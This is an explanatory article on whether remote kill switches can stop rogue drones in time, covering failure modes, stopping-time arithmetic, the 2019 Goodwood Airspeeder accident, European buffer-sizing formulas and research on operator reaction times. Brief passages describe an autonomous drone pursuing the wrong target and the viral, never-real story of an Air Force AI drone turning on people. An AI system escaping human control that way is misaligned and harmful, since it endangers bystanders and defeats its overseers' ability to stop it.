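# Can a remote kill switch stop a rogue drone in time?

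## Rogue drones, kill switches and the time to use them

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board, and a kill switch is any means for a person to disable it remotely. The switch may cut the motors so that the drone falls, make it land, send it back to its starting point, or disarm a weapon it carries. Many drones have one, and people often point to it in answer to the fear that a drone might turn rogue, meaning that it stops doing what its operator intends. If a command centre, where people supervise drones and send them orders, can disable the drone, is a rogue drone more than a problem for someone to fix quickly?

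A kill switch can stop a rogue drone in time only if somebody notices the trouble, decides to act and gets a command to a drone that still responds, all before the drone reaches anyone. That is easy over an empty field, but beside a crowd it may be impossible even when all the equipment works. In an article on Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a study by a former Pentagon official of what happens when armed machines fail, Gizmodo wrote that if a weapon with a person monitoring it began to fail, the controller "would just hit the kill switch". That description leaves out most of the difficulty.

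### How people fly a drone from the ground

According to *Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)*, an entry in the online aviation-safety reference SKYbrary, a drone system has three parts: the vehicle, a control system that is usually on the ground or a ship, and a link between the two. *Frequently Used Terms*, from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, also includes the pilot's station and the link in the aircraft system, along with the aircraft itself.

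A drone carries an autopilot, a small computer that reads the drone's motion and position from sensors and adjusts the motors many times a second. The person on the ground usually just picks a destination, a height or a route, and the autopilot turns that choice into motor speeds. A drone can therefore keep flying with nobody attending to it. This is much of what makes drones useful, but it also means a rogue drone does not simply drop out of the sky.

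CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a page for student pilots, distinguishes the uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, from the downlink, which carries the aircraft's status back. Pilots call the failure of either one a lost link. If only the downlink fails, the operator can still send a kill command but has little idea whether to send it or what it did. A kill command can't reach the drone once the uplink fails, though the operator may still be able to watch the accident on a screen.

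Ordinary controls already let an operator order a landing. A kill switch mainly adds a command that does not depend on the drone flying well. On some drones, this command goes through the same radio and autopilot as the ordinary controls, so a fault in either disables the switch too. A flight termination system avoids this by using its own equipment, separate from the normal controls and built to a stated reliability. The Government of Canada's *Canadian Aviation Regulations* (2019) defined such a system only by its result, that the flight ends when someone activates it, and the definition gave no time limit.

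### Four ways a drone goes rogue

The operator of a remote kill switch needs a link that carries the command, a drone that responds to it, and accurate information about what the drone is doing. How the drone went wrong determines which of these the operator still has.

The most familiar failure is a lost link, which the National Academies, advisers to the US government on science, define as a loss of contact after which the remote pilot can no longer manage the flight. By itself it is often harmless, because the drone falls back on a stored procedure such as flying home. The Canadian rules reserved "fly-away" for a worse failure, in which the link is lost and the aircraft also "no longer follows its preprogrammed procedures" or behaves predictably. Radio interference can cause the initial loss of link. SKYbrary's *Key Risk Areas of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)* mentions accident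 investigations in which interference became strong enough to override the control signals. In a fly-away the drone might still respond to a kill command, but a switch that shares the lost link cannot deliver one, and the operator usually knows only what the last message reported.

When a drone malfunctions, the link may still work, but the drone may not respond properly. A motor may fail, a sensor may stick, or the software may encounter a case that nobody tested. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even at the lowest rate, a program of a million lines would contain 100 errors. He also recounts how eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment. The operator also relies on sensors to judge what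 is happening, and one of those may be the part that failed.

The cause can also lie outside the drone. At a holiday drone show in Orlando in 2024, a drone crashed into a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. US accident investigators blamed several preventable errors before and during the show, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026). Drone shows take place close to crowds, so a stray drone has very little distance to travel before it hits someone.

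An intruder who takes over a drone leaves its link and responses working but uses them for another purpose. Scharre gives the example of two hackers who showed in 2015 that they could take over the steering, brakes and transmission of certain cars on the road. A hijacked drone responds promptly to the intruder, who may also forge what the operator sees.

Spoofing, the sending of false data, can divert a drone without taking it over. An autopilot that receives a false position still works normally, but it steers towards the wrong place and reports the false position to its operator. Höller (2026) reports in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* that a Ukrainian official said Russia was diverting Ukraine's attack drones into the Baltic states in this way.

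From outside, deliberate interference and a plain mistake can look the same. According to Estonia's defence minister, Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace 39 times on 12 days, and six had come down there (Daily Baltic, *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*, 2026). He left open whether routing errors or Russian interference caused the flights. If a ministry with wreckage to examine cannot settle the question in months, an operator is unlikely to settle it in seconds. The countries under the flight path have no kill switch for these drones. When at least four strayed over the Baltic states one night in November, NATO scrambled jets and residents were warned to take shelter (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026).

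The last way a drone can go rogue is the one films have made famous, in which its onboard software pursues the wrong target or goal. The link and every instrument can be working normally, so the operator sees nothing wrong until the drone attacks the wrong thing. Whether it responds to a stop command depends on how its makers built it. The best-known story of this type, about a US Air Force drone that turned on people, was an officer's thought experiment and never happened. It spread widely online in June 2023 (Demarest, 2023, *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*).

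Weapons that choose their own targets now exist, however, though Scharre wrote in 2016 that they "generally do not exist". On 6 July 2026 an AI-guided Russian drone flew at propane tanks at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall instead and killed three civilians, according to *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026). Investigators found no antenna in the wreckage, according to *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026). The drone had not turned on its senders, who wanted the station attacked. But without a link to the drone, nobody could have called it off, whatever its target.

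### Damage potential, and where the person stands

Scharre's concept of damage potential links these cases. It is the amount of damage a failing system could do before a human operator can correct it. Damage potential depends on the time from failure to corrective action and on the system's inherent hazard, which comes from its task and surroundings. A self-driving car, for example, is more dangerous in a crowded street than on a closed track. For weapons, Scharre adds the speed of attack, the ammunition on board and the distance the machine can cover. A bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs has far more damage potential than a small drone with a pistol, even if both select targets entirely by themselves. He also warns that identical weapons can share a flaw and fail together.

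A kill switch does not reduce a drone's inherent hazard while it is flying. It can only shorten how long that hazard lasts, and by how much depends on the person's place in the system. Scharre describes three arrangements of person and system.

With a human in the loop, the machine stops after each task and waits for approval. The person can stop an error before the next task, provided they have enough information to judge and are not just clicking "yes".

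With a human on the loop, the machine carries on unless the person intervenes. The time needed to correct the machine includes any communication delay and the time the person needs to understand that something is wrong and work out what to do.

With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene during the task, so an error can't be corrected until the machine finishes. For a weapon, that may not be until it runs out of ammunition.

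One drone can combine these arrangements. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), from the institute that published Scharre's study, recommends asking which one applies to each task. A drone cannot wait for someone to approve each correction for wind, so a person may be in the loop for firing a missile but only on the loop for flying. A kill switch is an on-the-loop device and does nothing until someone uses it.

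A drone also lacks a backup that other supervised machines have, because its crew can't walk over and physically disable it in flight. CNAS noted in 2015 that at least thirty countries had air and missile defences that could fire by themselves under human supervision. If one of those doesn't respond to a command to cease, its crew can reach it and disable it by hand.

A kill switch helps only if the operator has time to use it. Scharre illustrates this with a self-driving car. At motorway speed in dense traffic, a steering wheel and a brake give an inattentive driver "merely the illusion of control", but in a slow car with an attentive driver they add real safety. He concedes that even an attentive supervisor may learn of a failure only after it has done some harm, and can then only limit the damage. A late shutdown can still help if the machine does its damage in stages, but not if it is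 a drone that has already detonated its only warhead.

### The margin

The comparison between the time available and the time needed fits in one line:

margin = time to harm − (notice + decide + send + take effect)

Time to harm runs from the start of the fault until the drone can hurt someone or destroy something. Stopping time is the sum of four delays: how long people or instruments take to detect the fault, how long someone takes to decide, how long the command takes to reach the drone, and how long the drone then takes to become harmless. The drone can be stopped in time only if the margin, which is time to harm minus stopping time, is above zero.

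Car engineers already compare the time available to prevent a hazard with the time needed to prevent it. The industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, has a "fault tolerant time interval", which *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) describes as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. The car's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within that interval. The minimum is used because designers have to plan for the shortest case.

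The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) adds up the hardware, software, communication and human delays between the moment a rocket breaks a flight limit and the moment the abort is complete. Hardware usually accounts for less than a second. Where a person makes the decision, the human delay is usually the largest and also very uncertain. The FAA starts counting later than the formula does, though. If a drone drifts for ten seconds before it crosses its boundary, those seconds have already come out of its time to harm, and they belong under "notice".

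In an invented example, a four-rotor survey drone is flying at 15 metres a second, 45 metres up, when a fault turns it towards spectators 300 metres away. Time to harm is 300 ÷ 15 = 20 seconds. The operator takes 6 seconds to notice and 4 more to decide, the command takes 1 second to arrive, and the drone takes about 3 seconds to fall once its motors are off. Stopping time is therefore 14 seconds and the margin is 6 seconds, so the drone hits the ground at least 90 metres short of the crowd. Each later row of the table changes one thing.

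| Case (all times in seconds) | Notice | Decide | Send | Take effect | Stopping time | Time to harm | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 14 | 20 | +6 |
| Operator is busy with another drone | 16 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 24 | 20 | −4 |
| Operator phones a supervisor first | 6 | 12 | 1 | 3 | 22 | 20 | −2 |
| Command arrives only after several tries | 6 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 21 | 20 | −1 |
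| Drone has wings and glides on | 6 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 23 | 20 | −3 |
| Spectators stand 150 metres away | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 14 | 10 | −4 |

Any one delay can use up all the available time, however short the others are, and some delays have no upper limit. The "send" step never ends if the link never returns. The "take effect" step never ended at Goodwood in southern England in 2019, when a drone escaped and its kill switch had no effect.

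Every term can also be measured, at least roughly. An older American launch rule, in the FAA's *Flight hazard area analysis* (2012), required a distribution of delays as well as an average, including the variation in human response. The 2021 guidance tells launch operators to time their safety officers against different kinds of simulated malfunction, and notes that officers typically react more slowly when the vehicle had just looked normal. A drone operator could run the same trials with a stopwatch, and should keep the worst results. Suppose the operator in the example notices in 6 seconds nine times out of ten and in 14 seconds the tenth time. The drone would still reach the crowd one time in ten, even though the average margin is 5 seconds.

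Time to harm is the least certain number. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* reports that car engineers can record exactly when a fault begins but rely on subjective judgement for when the hazardous event starts. Drones add another uncertainty because people on the ground move. A cautious operator can at least calculate a minimum by dividing the distance to the nearest person by the drone's top speed. If the survey drone could reach 30 metres a second, its time to harm would fall from 20 seconds to 10, and the 14-second stopping time that looked adequate would be 4 seconds too long.

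## Calculating the time available: the Goodwood accident

The escape of a drone at Goodwood on 4 July 2019 is one of the few drone accidents that left enough measurements to calculate how much time there was to stop it. The drone had no flight recorder, but cameras on board and on the ground filmed it, and a video analyst used the footage to reconstruct its speed, height and position. *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), the final report from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), also calculates how quickly someone would have had to use the kill switch to protect the spectators.

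### Seven minutes and ten seconds

The Airspeeder was a four-rotor drone, 3 metres long and weighing 95 kg. It was a three-quarter-scale version of a racing aircraft meant to carry a person, and its Australian maker was showing it to about 200 guests, most of them on a roof terrace beside the airfield. The Festival of Speed, with 35,000 people attending, was about a nautical mile to the north-east, and Chichester, a city of about 27,000, was to the south-south-west.

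The maker had brought two of these drones. One had lost power and landed hard the day before, and the crew moved its electronic control box into the other without a detailed inspection. They tested the kill switch on the ground before the demonstration, and it worked.

The drone took off and flew four passes in front of the guests. About 65 seconds after take-off, while turning left in a climb, it levelled off. The pilot had not commanded this and realised that he had lost control. He immediately told the colleague beside him, whose job was to operate the kill switch. The colleague tried the switch, but nothing happened.

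The drone then climbed for 4 minutes 12 seconds, initially at about 2,000 feet a minute, until its battery weakened. The pilot told the guests to take cover, and they went down into the building. Airfield staff warned air traffic control. The analyst estimated that the drone reached 7,867 feet, give or take 750, which is inside the airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. The drone then sank, flipped upside down and hit a wheat field at about 23 metres a second, 875 metres from its take-off point and 40 metres from the nearest of a group of houses.

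Nobody was hurt, but the drone struck the ground with about 24,800 joules of energy. A blunt object could kill someone with about 140 joules, according to an oil-industry safety tool that the AAIB cites.

The whole flight lasted 7 minutes 10 seconds, so just over six minutes passed between the loss of control and the impact. The drone took more than three of those minutes to reach the airliners' airspace. This is a very long time to harm for a drone accident, and a crew with a working switch could have hesitated for a while and still had a positive margin. This crew's switch did not work, so they could not use the time or control where the drone came down. The wind was light that day, and the AAIB saw a significant possibility that a stronger wind would have carried the drone over Chichester.

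### A switch that could fail unnoticed

The kill switch had its own battery and its own radio link at 433 MHz, while the pilot's controls used 915 MHz. To trigger it, the operator had to type a command on a laptop with a bare transmitter hanging from a USB cable. The command was supposed to open a relay, an electrically operated switch, on the drone and cut power to the flight controller. Without instructions from the flight controller, the motors would stop and the drone would fall.

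The link ran only from the laptop to the drone, and the system had no heartbeat, a regular signal whose absence would have revealed a fault or triggered the shutdown. A broken link therefore went unnoticed until someone typed the command.

The makers had also wired the relay so that power kept flowing unless the switch actively interrupted it, because they wanted the pilot to keep control if the switch failed. In *A perspective on the Alauda drone crash at Goodwood Festival of Speed*, Williams (2021), an electronics engineer who specialises in interference, finds this understandable, because with the opposite wiring a brief fault in the switch could have destroyed the aircraft. He still considers the opposite wiring the safe choice. The AAIB does too, because the drone would then have fallen into an empty display area when the switch failed.

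The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) had based its permission to fly on the company's safety case, a set of documents that rated a radio link failure as "improbable" and listed the kill switch among the protections against it. The safety case did not cover what would happen if the switch failed too. It also specified a switch for every spotter, but there was only one on the day. The crew had walked the control box around the airfield to check the reception of the pilot's signal, but they did not do the same for the kill switch.

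The drone climbed because of its programmed response to a lost signal. The flight controller held the throttle at its last setting and levelled the aircraft, to keep it stable while the pilot tried to reconnect. The drone had lost the signal during a climbing turn. In a turn the rotors push partly sideways, so the motors must work harder than in a hover to hold the drone up, and harder still to lift it. Once the drone was level, all that thrust pointed straight up, so it climbed. If it had lost the signal during a steady hover, it would have stayed at roughly the same height.

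The company had told the CAA that without input from the pilot the drone would "lose altitude gradually and crash land". That was true only after the battery ran down, which could take up to eight minutes. The AAIB thought it would have been safer for the drone to shut itself down as soon as it lost the signal.

### What the investigators could establish

The AAIB concluded that the drone went out of control because its control systems lost their link with the ground. It could not establish why the link failed, but considered radio interference or a failure of the onboard control system likely.

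There is some evidence for each. The pilot's transmitter was set to 10 milliwatts, a hundredth of the power the company had used in Australia. Williams estimates that this would cut its range to a tenth. He adds that 915 MHz is directly above a band that mobile phones use to transmit. A guest's phone could in some circumstances have transmitted at 2 watts, 200 times the power of the pilot's transmitter. But the crew reported no signal problems during their survey or the previous day's flight, which used the same low power.

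All the onboard circuit boards failed an industry workmanship standard, and the control box had just been through a hard landing. Investigators found the radio receiver in pieces and thought the crash had probably broken it, though Williams points out that it had no visible clip and could have worked loose in flight.

The failure of the kill switch is harder to explain. Its relay and a battery lead had come off the circuit board, and when investigators reattached them the switch worked every time. The crash may have torn them off, or one may have come loose earlier. Williams also noticed that investigators recovered only one of the two small batteries and did not say which. If the missing battery powered the switch and was already missing at take-off, that would explain the failure, but the successful test before the flight counts against it. He also speculates that the motor controllers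 might have kept following the last instruction even after the flight controller shut down, because they drew their power straight from the main battery, but the AAIB states that the motors would have stopped.

The company's first account, in a report to the CAA 48 days after the accident, was different again. The company wrote that the crew had chosen not to use the switch because the drone had veered over the crowd, but when the investigators asked, the chief pilot confirmed that events had not happened in that order.

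### Two seconds to act

The crew at Goodwood had six minutes only because the drone went up. If it had carried on towards the terrace, they would have had seconds. The CAA had planned for that case. It limited the drone to a height of 20 metres and a speed of 11 metres a second, and required a safety buffer 45 metres wide between the display area and the spectators' building, with another 30 metres from the buffer to the viewing platform. If anything went wrong, the crew were to use the kill switch, and the drone would crash inside the buffer.

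A drone whose motors stop does not drop straight down. It keeps its forward speed as it falls, so the distance it covers depends on how long the fall lasts:

falling time = √(2 × height ÷ g) = √(2 × 20 ÷ 9.81) = 2.02 seconds

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. At 11 metres a second the drone travels 22 metres during the fall. The company had done this calculation and found the result comfortably within the 30-metre separation it had first proposed. But the calculation starts when the motors stop, and it leaves no time for anybody to notice a fault or type a command. The time available for those steps is whatever remains after the fall:

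latest shutdown = (distance ÷ speed) − falling time

For the 45-metre buffer, this gives 45 ÷ 11 − 2.02, or about 2.1 seconds from the moment the drone leaves the display area. The crew would have had 4.8 seconds to stop it short of the platform, 75 metres away.

Those figures hold only at the permitted speed, and the drone flew faster. The company's documents gave a top display speed of 16.7 metres a second. The video analysis showed an average of 12.9 and a peak of 25. The AAIB calculated the shutdown times for 11 and 16.7 metres a second, and the times for the other speeds come from the same formula.

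| Speed (metres a second) | Where the figure comes from | Distance covered in the fall | Latest shutdown to stay in the 45 m buffer | Latest shutdown to stay within 75 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Limit set by the CAA | 22 m | 2.1 s | 4.8 s |
| 12.9 | Average during the display | 26 m | 1.5 s | 3.8 s |
| 16.7 | Top speed in the company's plan | 34 m | 0.7 s | 2.5 s |
| 25 | Peak during the display | 50 m | none | 1.0 s |

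A faster drone leaves less time for a shutdown because it crosses the buffer sooner and travels farther while falling. At 25 metres a second, the drone would travel 50 metres horizontally during the fall, so even with an immediate shutdown at the edge of the display area, it would have landed beyond the buffer.

British guidance at the time did not specify a reaction time for planning. The AAIB compared its results with European guidance from October 2019, three months after the accident, which used 2 seconds. A crew that reacted in 2 seconds would have kept the drone inside the buffer at the permitted speed, with less than a metre to spare, but not at the average speed of the actual display.

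No one could have completed the company's written procedure in 2 seconds. If the pilot lost the signal, he was to repeat "DARK" over the radio while the spotters looked for people nearby and moved them away. He would then try to reconnect by walking closer or around obstacles. If that failed, he would repeat "kill", and the person at the switch would use it only if the drone was over clear ground. Ten seconds would be quick for all this, and a drone at the permitted speed covers 110 metres in that time.

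The CAA gave the crew another 3 seconds by cutting the height limit to 20 metres, which helped more than any drill could have. The company had first asked to fly at up to 400 feet (122 metres). A fall from that height lasts 5 seconds, and at 11 metres a second the drone would travel 55 metres horizontally, so the buffer would have failed even at the legal speed.

The arithmetic ignores air resistance, which would shorten the drone's path a little, and assumes level flight. A drone that is climbing when its motors stop keeps rising for a moment and takes longer to come down. At the rate of the Goodwood climb, about 10 metres a second, a fall from 20 metres would last 3.3 seconds instead of 2. The full 45 metres was not always available, because the drone flew parts of the first and third passes inside the buffer. The company had drawn the display area on a satellite image taken before the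 airfield narrowed its runway by 15 metres.

Among its 15 recommendations, the AAIB asked the CAA to publish guidance on how to calculate the size of such areas using up-to-date maps, accurate trajectories and the reaction times of people or automatic systems.

### How operators size the buffer now

For flights that need a permit of this kind, operators in Europe and Britain now use a common method called the specific operations risk assessment, or SORA, which comes from an international group of aviation authorities. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out the current version, 2.5, in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

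In SORA, a drone on its planned flight normally stays within the "flight geography", and two further zones surround it. The first is the "contingency volume". A drone that strays into it is behaving abnormally, so the crew must bring it back or land it. If the drone reaches the outer edge of the contingency volume, the crew must end the flight, and the drone should then come down within the second zone, the "ground risk buffer", which is a strip of ground beyond that edge.

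The width of the contingency volume is a sum of distances:

contingency width = position errors + (speed × reaction time) + manoeuvring distance

EASA suggests 7 metres for the position errors, made up of 3 for satellite navigation, 3 for imperfect position-keeping and 1 for the map. The reaction time is 1 second. The manoeuvring distance depends on how the drone gets out of trouble. A multirotor stops and hovers, and a winged drone has to turn around:

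stopping a multirotor = speed² ÷ (2 × g × tan of the pitch angle)

turning a winged drone = speed² ÷ (g × tan of the bank angle)

A multirotor flying at 10 metres a second that can pitch back by 45 degrees needs 7 + 10 + 5.1, or 22.1 metres. A winged drone flying at 30 metres a second and banking at 30 degrees needs 7 + 30 + 158.9, or 195.9 metres. The winged drone needs nearly nine times the room at three times the speed because the turning distance grows with the square of the speed.

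The contingency volume also has a top, since a drone can overshoot upwards. For a multirotor:

contingency height = planned height + altitude error + (0.7 × speed × reaction time) + speed² ÷ (2 × g)

The 0.7 comes from assuming the drone leaves at an angle of 45 degrees. The last term is the height it would gain if all its forward motion turned into climb. With a planned height of 100 metres and an altitude error of 1 metre, the contingency height for the multirotor flying at 10 metres a second is 113.1 metres.

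That height then sets the width of the ground risk buffer. The simplest rule makes the buffer as wide as the contingency volume is high, plus half the drone's largest dimension. For multirotors and helicopters, operators may instead calculate the fall:

ground risk buffer = speed × √(2 × contingency height ÷ g) + half the drone's largest dimension

This is the Goodwood calculation with a more cautious starting height. If the multirotor is 1.5 metres across, the simple rule gives a buffer of 113.9 metres and the falling formula gives 48.8 metres.

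A drone with a parachute travels forward while the canopy opens and then drifts with the wind:

parachute buffer = (speed × opening time) + (wind speed × contingency height ÷ rate of descent)

Winged drones need a larger buffer because they can glide. Their buffer is the contingency height multiplied by the glide ratio, which is the distance the drone travels forward for each metre it sinks. In EASA's example the contingency height is 149.5 metres and the glide ratio is 20, so a drone whose motor stops may come down 2,990 metres away. If the shutdown also locks the control surfaces so that the drone cannot glide, the simple rule applies and the buffer shrinks to 151 metres. A kill switch that only cuts the motor is therefore almost useless on a winged drone if people are nearby.

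The assumed reaction time of 1 second is half the figure the AAIB found in the 2019 guidance. EASA lets operators replace its assumptions if they have evidence, and allows a shorter time for fully automatic systems such as a geofence, a boundary stored in the drone. One second is very little time for a person. At Goodwood, it would have had to be enough for the pilot to recognise the fault and tell his colleague, and for the command to be typed.

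SORA also starts counting the one second of reaction time only when the drone leaves the flight geography, and its formulas give the ground risk buffer no reaction time of its own. The calculation therefore holds only if the shutdown begins at the outer edge of the contingency volume. At 30 metres a second, a one-second delay uses up 30 metres of buffer. The CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, the British version in force until October 2026, required the crew to carry out emergency procedures before the drone crossed that edge. EASA asks for them as soon as the drone reaches it. For riskier flights, EASA also requires that the buffer allow for delays in the drone's systems and that no single failure carry the drone outside the buffer.

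The CAA's *Operational volume, ground risk buffer and adjacent area* requires applicants to supply whatever technical details the CAA needs to check the sizes they give, such as a winged drone's turning radius and glide ratio, or the calculated fall of a multirotor.

Under the European formulas, the Goodwood drone needed more space than it had. At 11 metres a second and the planned height of 20 metres, the contingency volume is 24 metres and the ground risk buffer is 31. The total of 55 metres exceeds the 45-metre buffer but would have kept the drone off the viewing platform. At the 16.7 metres a second in the company's plan, the total is 91 metres, and at the recorded peak speed it is 160, more than twice the distance to the platform. Even these figures are too low, because they assume satellite navigation, which the drone did not have.

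A buffer also doesn't protect people if the shutdown fails. EASA has operators plan for that case by examining the population of a much larger area, which extends as far as the drone could fly in 3 minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. The more people live there, the more reliable the means of containing the drone must be. Three minutes is short for a real fly-away, since the climb alone at Goodwood lasted longer. The AAIB also describes a 25 kg winged drone that escaped in Latvia in May 2020 with enough fuel for 90 hours. At about 70 km/h, it would have covered 3.5 km in 3 minutes and 6,300 km before the fuel ran out. The authorities closed the airspace around Riga's airport during the search, and the drone was found in a tree 13 days later.

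### Time to harm for four kinds of drone

The same arithmetic gives a first estimate for other drones. The four cases below are invented and share these assumptions. A fault turns the drone straight towards the nearest people, who stay where they are. The drone keeps a constant speed, so time to harm is again distance divided by speed. There is no wind, and a falling drone meets no air resistance.

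The small quadcopter is filming at a height of 20 metres, 30 metres from a crowd, and flies at 10 metres a second. Its switch cuts the motors.

The delivery drone has wings and flies at 30 metres a second, 100 metres above the ground. A school playground lies 300 metres away. The kill switch cuts the motor and locks the control surfaces so that the drone falls instead of gliding.

The large long-endurance drone flies at 50 metres a second, 3,000 metres up and 30 km from the nearest town. Its kill switch puts it into a steep descent averaging 50 metres a second.

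The loitering munition is an armed drone that waits over an area and then dives into a target. It starts its dive 600 metres from the wrong target, at 60 metres a second. Its link still works, and its switch disarms the warhead within a second. The fault is its choice of target, which it makes as it begins the dive.

| Drone | Speed | Distance to people | Time to harm | Time for the shutdown to take effect | Time left to notice, decide and send |
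|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small quadcopter near a crowd | 10 m/s | 30 m | 3 s | 2 s | 1 s |
| Delivery drone | 30 m/s | 300 m | 10 s | 4.5 s | 5.5 s |
| Large long-endurance drone | 50 m/s | 30 km | 10 min | 1 min | 9 min |
| Diving loitering munition | 60 m/s | 600 m | 10 s | 1 s | 9 s |

The quadcopter's operator has exactly the one second that SORA assumes, which leaves no time for the radio. Moving the crowd back to 60 metres would give the operator four seconds.

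The nine minutes available to stop the long-endurance drone depend heavily on where the nearest people are and what the switch does. If the nearest people were in an airliner 15 km ahead, flying towards the drone at 250 metres a second, the two aircraft would meet in 50 seconds. If the switch only stopped the engine, a drone with a glide ratio of 20 could glide 60 km from that height, twice the distance to the town.

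## Noticing the fault and deciding to stop the drone

An operator has to notice that a drone has gone rogue and then decide to stop it. Each step can cause a delay, for different reasons. A louder alarm helps an operator who is looking at another screen, but not one who has seen the fault and is waiting for permission. At Goodwood both delays were short. The pilot was steering by hand, so he knew at once that he had not told the drone to level off, and the colleague beside him was there to work the switch. An operator supervising a drone on a programmed route can't notice a fault this way, because the drone turns without any command from the ground.

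### How long pilots take to respond

Simulator studies of traffic alerts give a rough measure of both delays together. In these studies a warning tells the drone's pilot that another aircraft is approaching, and the pilot has to turn the drone or change its height. Earlier experiments had presented one encounter after another, so the pilots were always expecting the next. An FAA researcher, Kevin Williams (2019), in *Minimum Information Requirements for an Unmanned Aircraft System Detect-and-Avoid Traffic Display*, wanted to know what happens when they are not. (He is not the engineer of the same name who studied the Goodwood crash.)

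He told 32 qualified pilots that their main job was to find and photograph burning trees from a simulated drone. During a mission of about 45 minutes, five other aircraft set off alerts, and two of them came close enough to require a manoeuvre. One of these two alerts had a sound and the other was silent. Half the pilots also had an alert box in their main field of view. The measured time ran from the alert until the drone began to manoeuvre, so it included noticing the alert, deciding what to do, entering the command and usually calling air traffic control. The last column below applies these times to the survey drone from the earlier example, which flies at 15 metres a second.

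| Condition | Response time | Distance the survey drone would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Warning sound, average | 21 s | 314 m |
| No sound, alert box in view, average | 28 s | 417 m |
| No sound, no alert box, average | 52 s | 781 m |
| Slowest recorded response | 67 s | 1,000 m |

In five of the 64 encounters, all with silent alerts and no box in view, the pilot never noticed the alert. Williams scored each of these as 67 seconds, so the true average for that condition is longer than 52 seconds. The pilots were not overloaded, since 22 of the 32 rated the photography as very or somewhat easy.

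The survey drone would reach its spectators in 20 seconds, so even the average response to a warning sound would come too late. A person holding a kill switch could be faster than the pilots, who contacted air traffic control before manoeuvring in 50 of the 64 encounters. But an instrument had already detected the problem for the pilots, and they had practised the response twice just before the mission. An operator facing a fault may not have that help. The reaction times of one or two seconds in European guidance suit a person who is watching one drone and expecting trouble, not a supervisor with other work to do.

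NASA (2020) reached a similar figure by testing small, light radars that drones could carry, which detect other aircraft later than large radars do. Most failures to keep a safe distance came when the pilot had less than 25 seconds of warning. NASA recommended a radar range of at least 2.5 nautical miles (4.6 km), enough to give 25 seconds of warning in the cases it tested. An operator whose drone flies within 25 seconds of people should therefore not count on a busy supervisor to protect those people.

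### One person, several drones

Companies that deliver parcels or inspect power lines want one person to oversee many drones, so a fault in any one of them takes longer to notice. If an operator looks at five drones in turn for 4 seconds each, a fault that begins just after a look goes unseen for 16 seconds, which is already longer than the whole stopping time in the survey drone example.

In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, NASA's Monk, Rorie and colleagues had 16 pilots each fly simulated missions with one, three and five drones. The pilots had to keep clear of other aircraft while they ran the drones' sensors. With five drones they still kept a safe distance, which surprised the researchers, but their efficiency at the mission fell drastically. The safety result is encouraging, but the traffic system alerted the pilots to which drone was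 in danger, and they would not have that help if a drone went wrong without setting off an alert.

American law has not yet settled how many drones one person may supervise beyond the range of sight. The Code of Federal Regulations lets a person fly only one ordinary small drone at a time without a waiver or exemption (*Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*, 2016). A new set of rules, Part 108, would make flights beyond sight routine. The FAA sent the final version for White House review on 10 July 2026 without making its substance public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It was still under review on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

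The FAA's August 2025 draft rule sets no single limit on how many drones one person may oversee. It makes a "flight coordinator" responsible for the drones in the air. According to *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), a lawyer's summary of the draft, a company may not assign a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. Autonomy Global, in its trade commentary *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, interprets the draft more narrowly, as allowing one person to oversee a whole fleet on routine automated missions but only one drone under the more restrictive permits.

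The number of drones assigned to one coordinator should depend on how many that person can manage in an emergency. A coordinator may manage twenty comfortably until one goes wrong, and the only way to learn the safe number is to fake a fault in one drone while the coordinator is busy with another, and time the response. The FAA's draft relies less on people than this suggests. DroneXL (2025) quotes the agency as writing that the industry has come to "rely on technology rather than human interaction or intervention" for safe flight. If the automation works, the coordinator rarely has to step in, and so will be out of practice when it fails.

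### Why attentive people miss faults

People are poor at watching for something that almost never happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed noticeably more of these after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. A drone supervisor has much the same task, but faults are far rarer than the double steps were.

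Automation bias is a different weakness: the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, or to assume that nothing is wrong because the machine has raised no alarm. In an experiment published by Linda Skitka and colleagues in 1999, people who had a computer to flag events in a simulated flight missed roughly four in ten of the events it failed to flag. People who watched the same instruments without the computer missed almost none. Shorter shifts can help with falling vigilance, but an operator who has just started a shift can still assume that all is well because no alarm has sounded.

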